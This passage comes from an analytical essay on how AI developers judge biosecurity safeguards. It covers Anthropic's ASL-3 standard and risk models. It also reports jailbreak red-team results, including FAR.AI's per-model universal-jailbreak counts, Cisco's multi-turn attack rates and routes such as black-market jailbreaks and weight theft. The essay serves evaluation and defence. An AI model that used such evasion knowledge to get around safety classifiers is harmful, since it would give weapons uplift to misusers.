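Only the radiological plans met this test, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and no field exceeded the threshold when the test was repeated. Because the rule requires improvement in both kinds of plan, a field that fell short may still have had some uplift in one. Nobody carried out any of the plans. The experts were asked for a percentage chance of success, which resembles the p that the calculation needs, but they could only guess from a written plan whether someone would fail while doing the work, as most people did in the laboratory trial.

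It is also uncertain how much the answer depends on who counts as a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for such a pattern in the cell-growing task and found none, but nearly all their participants had little experience, so they were very unlikely to detect one. If the review is right, a developer that bases its success curve on complete beginners will underestimate the risk from biology students.

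Experts have to estimate what trials haven't measured, and the laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check their estimates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) to predict the trial's results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. These forecasts were nearly twice the actual success rate without models and about five times the actual rate with them. A developer that relied on the same people for p_pre would have built stronger safeguards than 2025 models needed. Overestimating the risk is better than underestimating it, but one trial can't show that experts usually overestimate.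 Anthropic's doubt that anyone can yet base such numbers on real statistics is understandable.

The baseline is also disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. Many people think inexperience offers more protection because they believe laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing. The trial gives the paper some support, since more than half the internet group learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. If the paper is right, p_none is higher than many assume, which would reduce the share of the harm for which a model is responsible. But good advice would also make up more of what a novice lacks, so a model that supplied it would raise p_pre too.

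The trials can't be used to estimate f(t), the length of time people persist, because the researchers set the length themselves. Eight weeks of four-hour sessions also can't show how a novice would do after forty weeks, and in the worked example the forty-week novice accounts for about two-thirds of the added deaths. A trial that long would cost several times as much, and its models would be out of date before it ended.

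## Standards written in words, and whether they are met

Nobody can yet measure most of the inputs to such a calculation, so developers have mostly written their standards in words. The best documented is Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard, which the company applied when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It required measures to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's abilities with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to decide what "robust" and "persistent" meant in practice before it could show that it had met the standard.

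### How Anthropic reads its own standard

The standard's seven criteria required Anthropic to map the threats, build several layers of defence, test them with red teams, repair failures promptly, monitor the system, control any access with reduced safeguards, and cover copies of the model that run on partners' systems. The criteria leave room for judgement. For example, repairs must be quick enough that the system does not "meaningfully" increase anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe.

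In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, rather than a numerical target. It supports this reading by noting that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. Anthropic treats the standard as a promise to end that situation, and it concluded that it had done so because such jailbreaks had become significantly harder to develop or obtain.

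That conclusion compares the safeguards with what came before them, so it does not establish that they are strong enough. In the uplift model's worked example, an eight-week delay removed two-thirds of the added harm, but the remaining harm was still more than twice the limit of 20 deaths a year.

### The readings it rejected

Anthropic acknowledges that the standard could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path to harm, including very unlikely ones, or to build safeguards that are 100% effective against the threats it has identified. It rejects these readings for two reasons. First, the policy's text doesn't include such a strict requirement, and its provisions on repair and monitoring make sense only if defences sometimes fail. Second, Anthropic takes the policy's description of itself as "proportional" and "iterative" to mean that it need not adopt disproportionate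 measures, which could draw effort away from other safety work.

These reasons rule out requiring perfect protection, but they don't show that "significant obstacles" in the likeliest paths are enough. An intermediate reading requires the total risk remaining across all paths to be acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force at the time, supports that reading. It opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version of the policy similarly. The monitoring criterion also requires evidence that the system is operating "within the accepted risk range", which is hard to provide unless someone has decided what range is acceptable.

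Anthropic had no numbers for the individual paths, but it still judged which were likely. It could have made an equally rough judgement about whether the total was "acceptable", even without a number for that.

Another difficulty with defending the most likely path is that misusers adapt. Once public jailbreaks become rare, people who would have used one will look for something else, and the third most likely path may become the most likely. A developer therefore has to rank the paths again with the safeguards in place. Anthropic considers the alternatives one by one, but it has less evidence for judging them unlikely than it has for its judgement about public jailbreaks.

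### How much help a novice needs

The argument assumes that a novice would need substantial guidance, with dozens of queries spread over weeks or months. Anthropic adopted this assumption after consulting specialists, including some from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. If so, a jailbreak that yields one answer or works for a single day is nearly harmless. To help a novice enough, a jailbreak must work across most of a field, keep the model's answers good and stay open for a long time. Anthropic therefore said when it announced the safeguards that they do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

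The same safeguards can delay a novice by months or by days, depending on whether he can save answers for later. Suppose his project needs 60 answers and a universal jailbreak works one day in ten. If he can use only three answers a day, as the experts in Clymer and colleagues' safety case judged, he needs twenty days when the jailbreak works, which means waiting about 200 days in total. If he can ask all 60 questions in one afternoon and save the answers, he needs only one such day and will usually get it within ten days.

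Anthropic accepts that someone might quickly draw up a good plan with the model and then carry it out alone, and says it has no confident view of how likely this is. It "provisionally" left such cases out of its main analysis because a person with weeks or months to spend would probably gain far more from continuing advice. It says the safeguards reduce this risk too, though it is less sure by how much.

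The assumption was reasonable for the models of early 2025, because laboratory problems turn up as the work goes on and a novice can't ask about a failure before it happens. But it weakens as models improve. Newer models already avoid several of the planning mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the laboratory trial, and a better first plan leaves a novice with fewer questions. Anthropic says it will monitor how long a novice needs access, and a change in that length would matter more than almost any red-team result.

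A second assumption is that the misuser wants the kind of weapon the classifiers cover. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against other approaches, which it considers less likely.

### Seven routes to sustained help

Given these assumptions, Anthropic examined seven ways in which a misuser might get sustained help:

| Route | Why Anthropic expects it to be rare |
|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | Hard to find, and usually quick to repair |
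| A universal jailbreak that the misuser finds himself | He would have to find it well before bounty hunters and other testers |
| A private jailbreak from someone else, perhaps on a black market | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk detection |
| Abuse of an exemption for a vetted customer | Anthropic checks these customers, monitors their use and watches for leaked credentials |
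| Theft of the model's weights by the misuser | Security controls stop the vast majority of attackers |
| A stolen copy that somebody else has made widely available | The theft is difficult, and Anthropic would try to shut the copy down |
| Innocent-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | The classifiers' design is meant to catch them |

Anthropic gives most weight to the public jailbreak because, without the new safeguards, it would be by far the easiest route. It calls the other six routes unlikely but doesn't say how unlikely. Even if each is unlikely, the chance that at least one opens could be fairly high. If each had an independent 5% chance of opening in a given year, for example, the combined chance would be about 26%. Anthropic may have much smaller chances in mind, but a 5% chance could also be called unlikely.

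The argument about private jailbreaks is partly economic. Anthropic pays bounty hunters between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and it calculates that the top reward comes to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. This gives a finder good reason to report the jailbreak. However, the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has almost $30,000, so he could outbid the top reward, although he would have little left for his project. A seller could also earn more by selling to several buyers. Anthropic replies that each additional buyer makes the company more likely to find out, which seems right when there are many buyers but less so for two or three discreet sales. It says it will look for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than it pays, and it may raise its rewards if it finds them.

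### One day in five to ten

The report gives an approximate number in one place, where Anthropic expects effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on one day in five to ten, or fewer. That is at most about 37 to 73 days a year. "Publicly" means that someone could readily find one by searching the internet for a term such as "jailbreak". This can be a demanding target if novices need weeks of help, though the number of days may seem high to readers who think of safeguards as either holding or broken.

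The uplift model's worked example, which uses invented numbers, gives a rough idea of how much meeting the target would reduce deaths. Suppose the open days are evenly spread, each gives the novice one day of full help, and he gets nothing from the AI model in between. A novice who persists for forty weeks then gets eight weeks of help if one day in five is open. With the same ten attempts and the same interpolation, the AI model would add about 16 deaths a year at one open day in five and about 5 at one in ten, compared with 141 without safeguards. Either result would satisfy a limit of 20. If novices could collect all the help they needed on one open day, the figure would rise back towards 141, so the target's effect depends heavily on the assumption about dozens of queries.

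The target also doesn't specify whether the days can be consecutive. One day in five could mean 73 separate days in a year or one unbroken spell of more than ten weeks. By Anthropic's account of what novices need, scattered days would be of limited use to them, while the long spell could cover much of a project. Adding a limit on the longest spell would therefore be useful.

Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to fix. If the usual fix takes five days, the target allows roughly 7 to 15 public universal jailbreaks a year. One attack that took ten weeks to fix would use up nearly all the time the target allows.

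The report gives the figure as a forecast and doesn't make it a limit. If jailbreaks prove much more common, Anthropic thinks it would very likely notice and be able to "consider costly remediations". When Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the officer responsible for the policy has 30 days to investigate and take corrective action, but the procedure sets no limit on the number of open days.

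### The red-team evidence

The main evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes from a public challenge. Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an earlier version of its classifiers. A grader compared each answer with a list of details that an unprotected model would typically give, and told participants how they had done. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four took at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

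Even a good method didn't seem to make the rest easy. Participants who had already answered seven questions still needed at least three hours for the last one, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, which a real misuser doesn't get.

But 50 hours is the average for those who succeeded, not the time an average person would need. The other 335 may have failed or may have lost interest after an evening, and the results don't show which. The result is reassuring about a lone novice with no gift for this kind of work, but less so about the public as a whole, because the first person to succeed can publish the method, and 50 hours is little more than a working week. Protection against public jailbreaks depends on how long the fastest person takes to find one and how quickly the developer fixes it.

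In an earlier study, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

Anthropic gives reasons why these results may not carry over to the product it released. Participants in the challenge attacked earlier classifiers, and the deployed ones may be easier to get past because they are smaller and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer honest requests. The challenge concerned chemistry, and other questions may be easier to get answered. Attackers will also gain experience with safeguards that were new to them in 2025, though defenders will gain experience too.

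Anthropic tested the classifiers it was about to release mainly with automated tests. They blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of recorded attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This suggests that the new classifiers, though smaller, were not weaker. However, replaying recorded attacks doesn't test whether the classifiers can stop people who change their approach when an attack fails.

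The company tested its repairs in a similar way. It split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of questions wrongly blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could add days.

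### Whether a jailbroken model still helps

Part of the case rests on the quality of the answers jailbreaks extract. In the challenge, successful answers scored about 4.8 points on average across the eight questions, while an unprotected model scored 7.0. The gap probably overstates the loss in quality because, as Anthropic points out, participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

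In a small trial that tested the point more directly, Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though Anthropic gave them an extra day because of technical problems.

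If this held generally, developers could worry much less about jailbreaks. But a trial with groups of eight can easily miss a moderate benefit, and this one covered a single jailbreak, which Anthropic says should not be taken as typical. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) cite research from 2026 reporting that the loss of ability disappears as models become more capable, and they conclude that developers can't rely on it for safety. A safety argument from 2025 that relied on degraded answers would need new evidence for 2026 models.

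Anthropic had a good case that it met the standard, as it interpreted it, in May 2025. The challenge and the automated tests together are strong evidence that novices could no longer get a working universal jailbreak as easily as before. The case is weaker if the standard requires acceptably low total risk, because that risk depends on how many people try, how much help they need and how they react to the obstacles.

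### From a list of controls to a strong argument

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed levels. In its July 2026 policy, it keeps the term ASL-3 for the protections already in place, but for future models it considers lists of controls overly rigid and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends a "strong argument" that neither the developer's products nor stolen weights make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require a convincing case that people can't get around the safeguards reliably and for long.

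This wording is about the outcome, so a developer could put large obstacles in the two most likely paths and still fail if the remaining paths made a catastrophe significantly more likely. In that respect, the recommendation is stricter than Anthropic's own reading of the 2025 standard, but it has less force because it is advice to the whole industry.

Anthropic separately promises to maintain its existing protections, with classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones. This sets only a minimum, which does not rise as models improve. Anthropic also expects to meet the recommended test, which would require it to strengthen the safeguards as needed.

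OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar language. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with High capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework called for a safety case, which an internal governance body had to find adequate before general release. OpenAI's test has the advantage of putting figures on severe harm. But "sufficiently", "adequate" and "significantly" don't specify how much risk may remain, and the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it has met the test.

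Under both tests, safeguards can also come before proof of danger. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry and added safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. The GPT-5.6 models have the same rating. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. Both companies resolved doubts about capability in favour of protection, but neither test includes a rule for resolving doubts about whether the protection is good enough.

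Anthropic writes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is, and that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Its own arrangements partly achieve this. Outside reviewers assess the reasoning in its risk reports and can publish their disagreements. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a framework built on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that the company can rewrite at any time, depends on trusting the company.

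That is largely true, though a flexible policy can also lead to more caution than its text demands. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). People outside the company could not have predicted from the phrase "strong argument" when such a pause would come, and they can't tell from it when the pause should end.

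### A floor set by what others already do

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safety of AI systems, has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, a developer should use the defences already used in other developers' products, so that widely known jailbreaks and simple combinations of them do not reliably work. Applying the standard does not require estimating harm or describing the attacker. It covers cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties, including explosives.

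Timm and colleagues tested four leading models against it in July 2026. They collected 67 publicly known or easily adapted techniques and built 1,000 combinations at random, while an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tried each combination on a few requests in each of five fields and kept only those that worked on at least half, which they then tested on larger sets. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field.

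| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures are useful for comparing models but not for estimating what an attack would cost. A novice without the software would have to build or buy something similar, or find a jailbreak that someone has posted. Still, 385 of an expert's first 500 guesses worked on Grok 4.5, and hardly anyone would need a systematic search to jailbreak a model like that.

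The totals combine five fields, but in biology the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5. The $58 is therefore the cost of a jailbreak in at least one of the five fields, not the cost of getting help with a biological weapon.

The zero also doesn't show that Grok 4.5 is safe in biology. When people checked a sample of the automated grader's verdicts, they found that it had missed a third of the real successes in that field. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The same error can't easily explain the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. Reviewers read 100 responses from each of two models, the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking disputed cases.

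A pass has other limits as evidence. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so that could mean 300,000 or more that work. FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which tend to be more powerful and more expensive. It didn't check whether the answers were correct or how much they would help anyone. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model.

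Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it. If two companies already run such safeguards in widely used products, a third can't easily argue that they are impracticable or out of proportion to the risk. Under the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, the other companies' use of the safeguards would be strong evidence against a company that had left them out. The standard also takes little effort to apply, and outsiders can apply it without seeing the company's confidential threat models. That is a considerable advantage over a "strong argument" that only the company and its chosen reviewers can read in full.

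FAR.AI's standard can show which developers are behind the others, but it takes the industry's best practice as given. In 2023, when universal jailbreaks worked on practically every model, a standard based on common practice would have required very little. Such a standard would also weaken if the leading companies relaxed their safeguards together. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences develop, but these revisions can't show that best practice is good enough for a model with a given ability to do harm.

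The least protected models still matter for total harm, because misusers can choose among models. Timm and colleagues warn that people whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another. Raising the weakest developers' safeguards to the level of the best might do more for the public than improving the best further, and FAR.AI's floor is meant to do this.

### Cisco's tests

Tests by the technology company Cisco seem to contradict the good results for Claude and GPT. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biology. According to Digital Trends, Amy Chang, who leads the research, told the newspaper that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

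Some of the coverage made the finding look worse than it was. The headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) adds that success rates reached 88%. That figure appears to come from a different Cisco study, published two months earlier. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and profanity, and found that between 7.89% and 88.30% of attacks over several turns succeeded. The models were tested without the filters that companies add to their products. The 88% therefore doesn't measure resistance to bioweapon queries or the strength of deployed safeguards.

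The May study still shows that results depend on how a model is tested. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and longer attacks 11.16%. The rates were 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's three models resisted longer attacks better than single prompts. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, so a developer that reports only single-prompt results can badly misjudge how well its model resists the "persistent attempts" that Anthropic's standard is about.

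The biological result from July is compatible with FAR.AI's, because Cisco's researchers showed that they could obtain some dangerous answers, while FAR.AI looked for methods that work on at least three-quarters of a field. Anthropic's public challenge produced both outcomes, since 339 people got past the classifiers on one question and four did so on all eight. Cisco's finding does not undermine Anthropic's argument if a misuser needs dozens of good answers. But if a handful is enough, a safeguard that fails within five turns offers little protection, however rare universal jailbreaks become.

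Some failures have also occurred in ordinary use. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking about poisons and biological weapons, according to Digital Trends' summary of the newspaper's investigation. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved. Monitoring therefore caught at least some of these users, but only after the model had answered.

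## When nobody knows who the attackers are

OpenAI noticed people asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, so it could ban them. It can't know how many others it missed, what they wanted or how long they would have kept trying. Every developer has this problem, yet threat matching and harm-based standards both require some idea of what the attackers are like.

### Five things a developer may not know

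Evidence can reduce some kinds of ignorance about attackers much more than others:

| What the developer may not know | Evidence that helps | What stays hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many people try | Flagged and banned accounts | Attempts that nobody notices |
| What they want | Conversations, police investigations | Purposes that people hide |
| How skilled and patient they are | Red teams, bounties, records of how long users keep trying | How long the most persistent few would go on |
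| Whether they share methods | Searches of forums and black markets | Private exchanges |
| How they react to safeguards | What users do after a refusal or a ban | Reactions to models that don't exist yet |

Patience is probably the easiest to study, because account records show how long people keep trying after a refusal. Skill is becoming harder to judge. Investigators used to infer it from the quality of the attack, but a model can now supply much of that quality. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that low-risk and high-risk actors are no longer separated by technical skill but by "orchestration", roughly how well someone organises AI systems to do the work.

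Developers can look for attack methods that people share with each other. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company pays outside firms to search hidden parts of the web for universal jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and leaked credentials. If the firms find no jailbreaks, that is good evidence that none is circulating widely, but a few people could still be sharing one privately.

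How many attackers there are and what motivates them are the hardest things to learn. History suggests that few capable people want to cause mass death. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. People who have a motive rarely also have the expertise and resources.

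This record is less reassuring about novices, because the restraint of biologists, who already have the skill, is no evidence about people who have the motive and lack only the skill. Amodei worries about the second group. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he wrote that there may be many such people and that sooner or later one of them would act. The record is also too short to set a low limit on how often such attacks happen. By the earlier statistical rule, 25 years without a deadlier attack are compatible with a rate of about one every eight years.

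Terrorism specialists have another reason to expect few attempts. A May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. These are good reasons to think that most extremists will avoid biological weapons while such weapons remain difficult. But if a model made one cheap and reliable, the same preference would become a reason to choose it.

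The same imbalance in what specialists feel able to judge appears in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which considers how wars other than those between great powers might increase the danger of catastrophic terrorism as AI spreads. It splits the expected harm into the rate of attempts, the chance of success and the severity of an attack. It concludes that a higher chance of success is likely, but expresses less confidence about the number of attempts and their severity.

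### Whom developers have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of possible biological misuse. To the company's knowledge, no private firm had published such evidence before. The people involved were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and some were on state-supported projects. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

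In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, and the company judged that the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help.

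The other three projects met little or no resistance. Two of them involved toxins and venoms, and Anthropic says its classifier allowed that work by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The company concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

None of the five was a novice. That doesn't show that novices aren't trying, because Anthropic chose "the most notable and novel" activity it had found and says the cases are not typical. It also considers open malice to be often a sign of low sophistication. A beginner who states a harmful purpose and is refused wouldn't make a notable case, so many such people could have tried without appearing in the report. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35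 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search started from institutions, so it couldn't find a person acting alone.

David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, drew a stronger conclusion in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He wrote that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI, since "we now have clear evidence that some actors will." That is true of cyberattacks and fraud, and the same report has many examples of both. For biology, his conclusion goes further than Anthropic's. The five cases show that skilled people will get around access rules to pursue potentially dangerous research, which is worrying, but they aren't evidence that anyone tried to kill large numbers of people.

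The users a developer catches attempting misuse are a biased sample of everyone who attempts it. Careless people are easier to catch, careful ones may look like ordinary scientists, and no company can see someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. The number detected is therefore a minimum, provided the people counted really meant harm. Detected users could be less skilled on average than attackers as a whole, because careful ones escape detection. Published cases could instead make attackers seem more skilled than they are, because companies write about the unusual ones.

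To estimate how many misusers it misses, a developer could use a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose automated monitoring flags 40 misusers, investigators working separately find 20, and 10 people are on both lists. The monitoring caught half of the people the investigators found, so if it caught the same share of all misusers, there are about 80 in total. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but someone careful enough to escape one will often escape the other, so the true number is probably higher.

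Even this rough estimate requires monitoring that developers may not continue. In 2025, Anthropic said that reviewing past conversations could show which jailbreaks people used and how often they found new ones. By February 2026, it had given this review less priority because it had not found the results actionable enough. That change may be sensible for stopping misuse, but it leaves the company with less evidence about who gets past its safeguards.

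Where evidence is scarce, researchers have turned to forecasts. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper published in October 2026 by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and others, examines how such an event might happen and which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Such predictions are welcome because few claims in this field can be proven wrong. They can help a developer choose which paths to obstruct, but they don't estimate how many people will attempt an attack in a given year.

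### One safeguard and three verdicts

As a made-up example, suppose a developer's safeguards take 50 hours to evade. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that every attacker gives up after 20 hours, and a 10% chance that two people a year will persist for up to 300 hours. Each person who gets through has a 1% chance of causing the harm.

In the more likely case, nobody gets through, so the expected number of successes is zero. In the worse case, both persistent attackers get through, which gives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 expected successes a year. The worse case has a probability of 0.1, so the overall expected number is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year.

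The developer could judge its safeguards by the likeliest attacker, by the expected harm or by the worst case. Every success does the same damage here, so the harm limit T can be a number of successes a year:

| Harm limit T | Match the likeliest attacker (0) | Limit the expected harm (0.002) | Limit the worst case (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.005 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
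| 0.03 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If each successful attack killed a thousand people, these limits would be 1, 5 and 30 expected deaths a year. Matching the most likely attacker gives a pass at every limit because that rule ignores the persistent attackers. It would still give a pass with 2,000 persistent attackers instead of two. The other two rules disagree only at the middle limit, so a developer whose limit is 0.03 doesn't need to decide whether expected harm or the worst case is the better test.

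Making the safeguards moderately stronger wouldn't change any conclusion. A safeguard that takes 250 hours to evade stops the same people as one that takes 50, since nobody in the example gives up between 20 hours and 300. Real attackers' stopping points would be spread more evenly, but a developer that doesn't know how long its most persistent attackers keep trying can't tell how much risk it would remove by making a safeguard take another hundred hours to evade.

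Monitoring can change the expected harm. Suppose the developer had a 50% chance of noticing each persistent attacker over a year, and it noticed none. In the worse case, it would have a one in four chance of missing both attackers, so the probability of the worse case falls from 10% to about 2.7%. The expected harm falls to about 0.0005, which is below even the strictest limit. If the developer had only a 10% chance of noticing each attacker, the probability would fall only to 8.3% and the expected harm to 0.0017, so the safeguards would still fail the 0.001 limit. A report that nobody got through is therefore weak evidence without an estimate of how often the developer would have noticed.

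Whether attackers share methods affects the result even more. Suppose a hundred other people try each year and would normally give up after 20 hours. In the worse case, one of the two persistent attackers publishes a method, and all hundred use it before the developer can repair the safeguards. If each of them then has the same 1% chance of success as a persistent attacker, the expected number of successes in the worse case rises from 0.02 to 1.02, and the weighted figure rises from 0.002 to about 0.1. It could therefore be more useful to learn whether attackers share methods than whether there are two persistent attackers or four.

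### Between the expected case and the worst

Few specialists would insist on exactly 10%. They might say that the probability of the worse case is between 5% and 30%, and that they have no good reason to pick one number in that range.

A theorem in economics describes one way of deciding with such a range. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, considered a person who has a set of probability distributions, C, instead of a single one. The person calculates the expected utility of an option f under each distribution P in C, and values the option at the lowest result:

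J(f) = min ∫ u(f) dP, over all P in C

Here u is the utility of an outcome. The person then chooses the option with the highest J, hence the name maxmin expected utility.

In the example, the probabilities range from 5% to 30%, so the highest expected harm is 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.006. The safeguards therefore fail if the limit is 0.005 and pass if it is 0.03. The rule is the same as limiting expected harm if C contains only 10%, and the same as limiting the worst case if C contains every probability from zero to 100%. Between these extremes, the wider the range of probabilities the developer takes seriously, the closer the rule is to limiting the worst case.

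Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Three are standard: the person can rank all options consistently, small changes don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking, and an option that is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall. A fourth, certainty-independence, says that if someone prefers option f to option g, mixing both with the same guaranteed outcome must not reverse the preference. This weakens a classical condition, which requires the same for mixing with any third option, including an uncertain one.

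The fifth condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options never thinks a mixture of them is worse than either. For example, a person betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of red and black might value red and black equally, yet prefer to let a fair coin choose the colour, because that guarantees an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Ordinary expected utility theory does not allow that preference.

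Their theorem shows that a person meets these conditions exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set C of distributions reproduce all their choices. (Convex means any mixture of two distributions in the set is in the set.) C is unique if the person prefers at least one option to another. But the theorem derives C from the person's preferences and doesn't determine how wide it ought to be. A developer whose C runs from 5% to 30% and one whose C runs from zero to 100% can both meet every condition.

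The maxmin rule also compares options, including the burdens they impose, whereas a harm limit only determines whether each option is acceptable. Suppose a stronger safeguard would stop every attacker, but honest users would lose as much from it as from 0.01 successes a year. If the probabilities range from 5% to 30%, the weaker safeguard does harm equal to at most 0.006 successes a year, so the rule keeps it. If every probability is allowed, that harm could reach 0.02, so the rule chooses the stronger safeguard. A developer that instead applied a limit of 0.005 to the range from 5% to 30% would have to reject the weaker safeguard, however much the stronger one burdened honest users.

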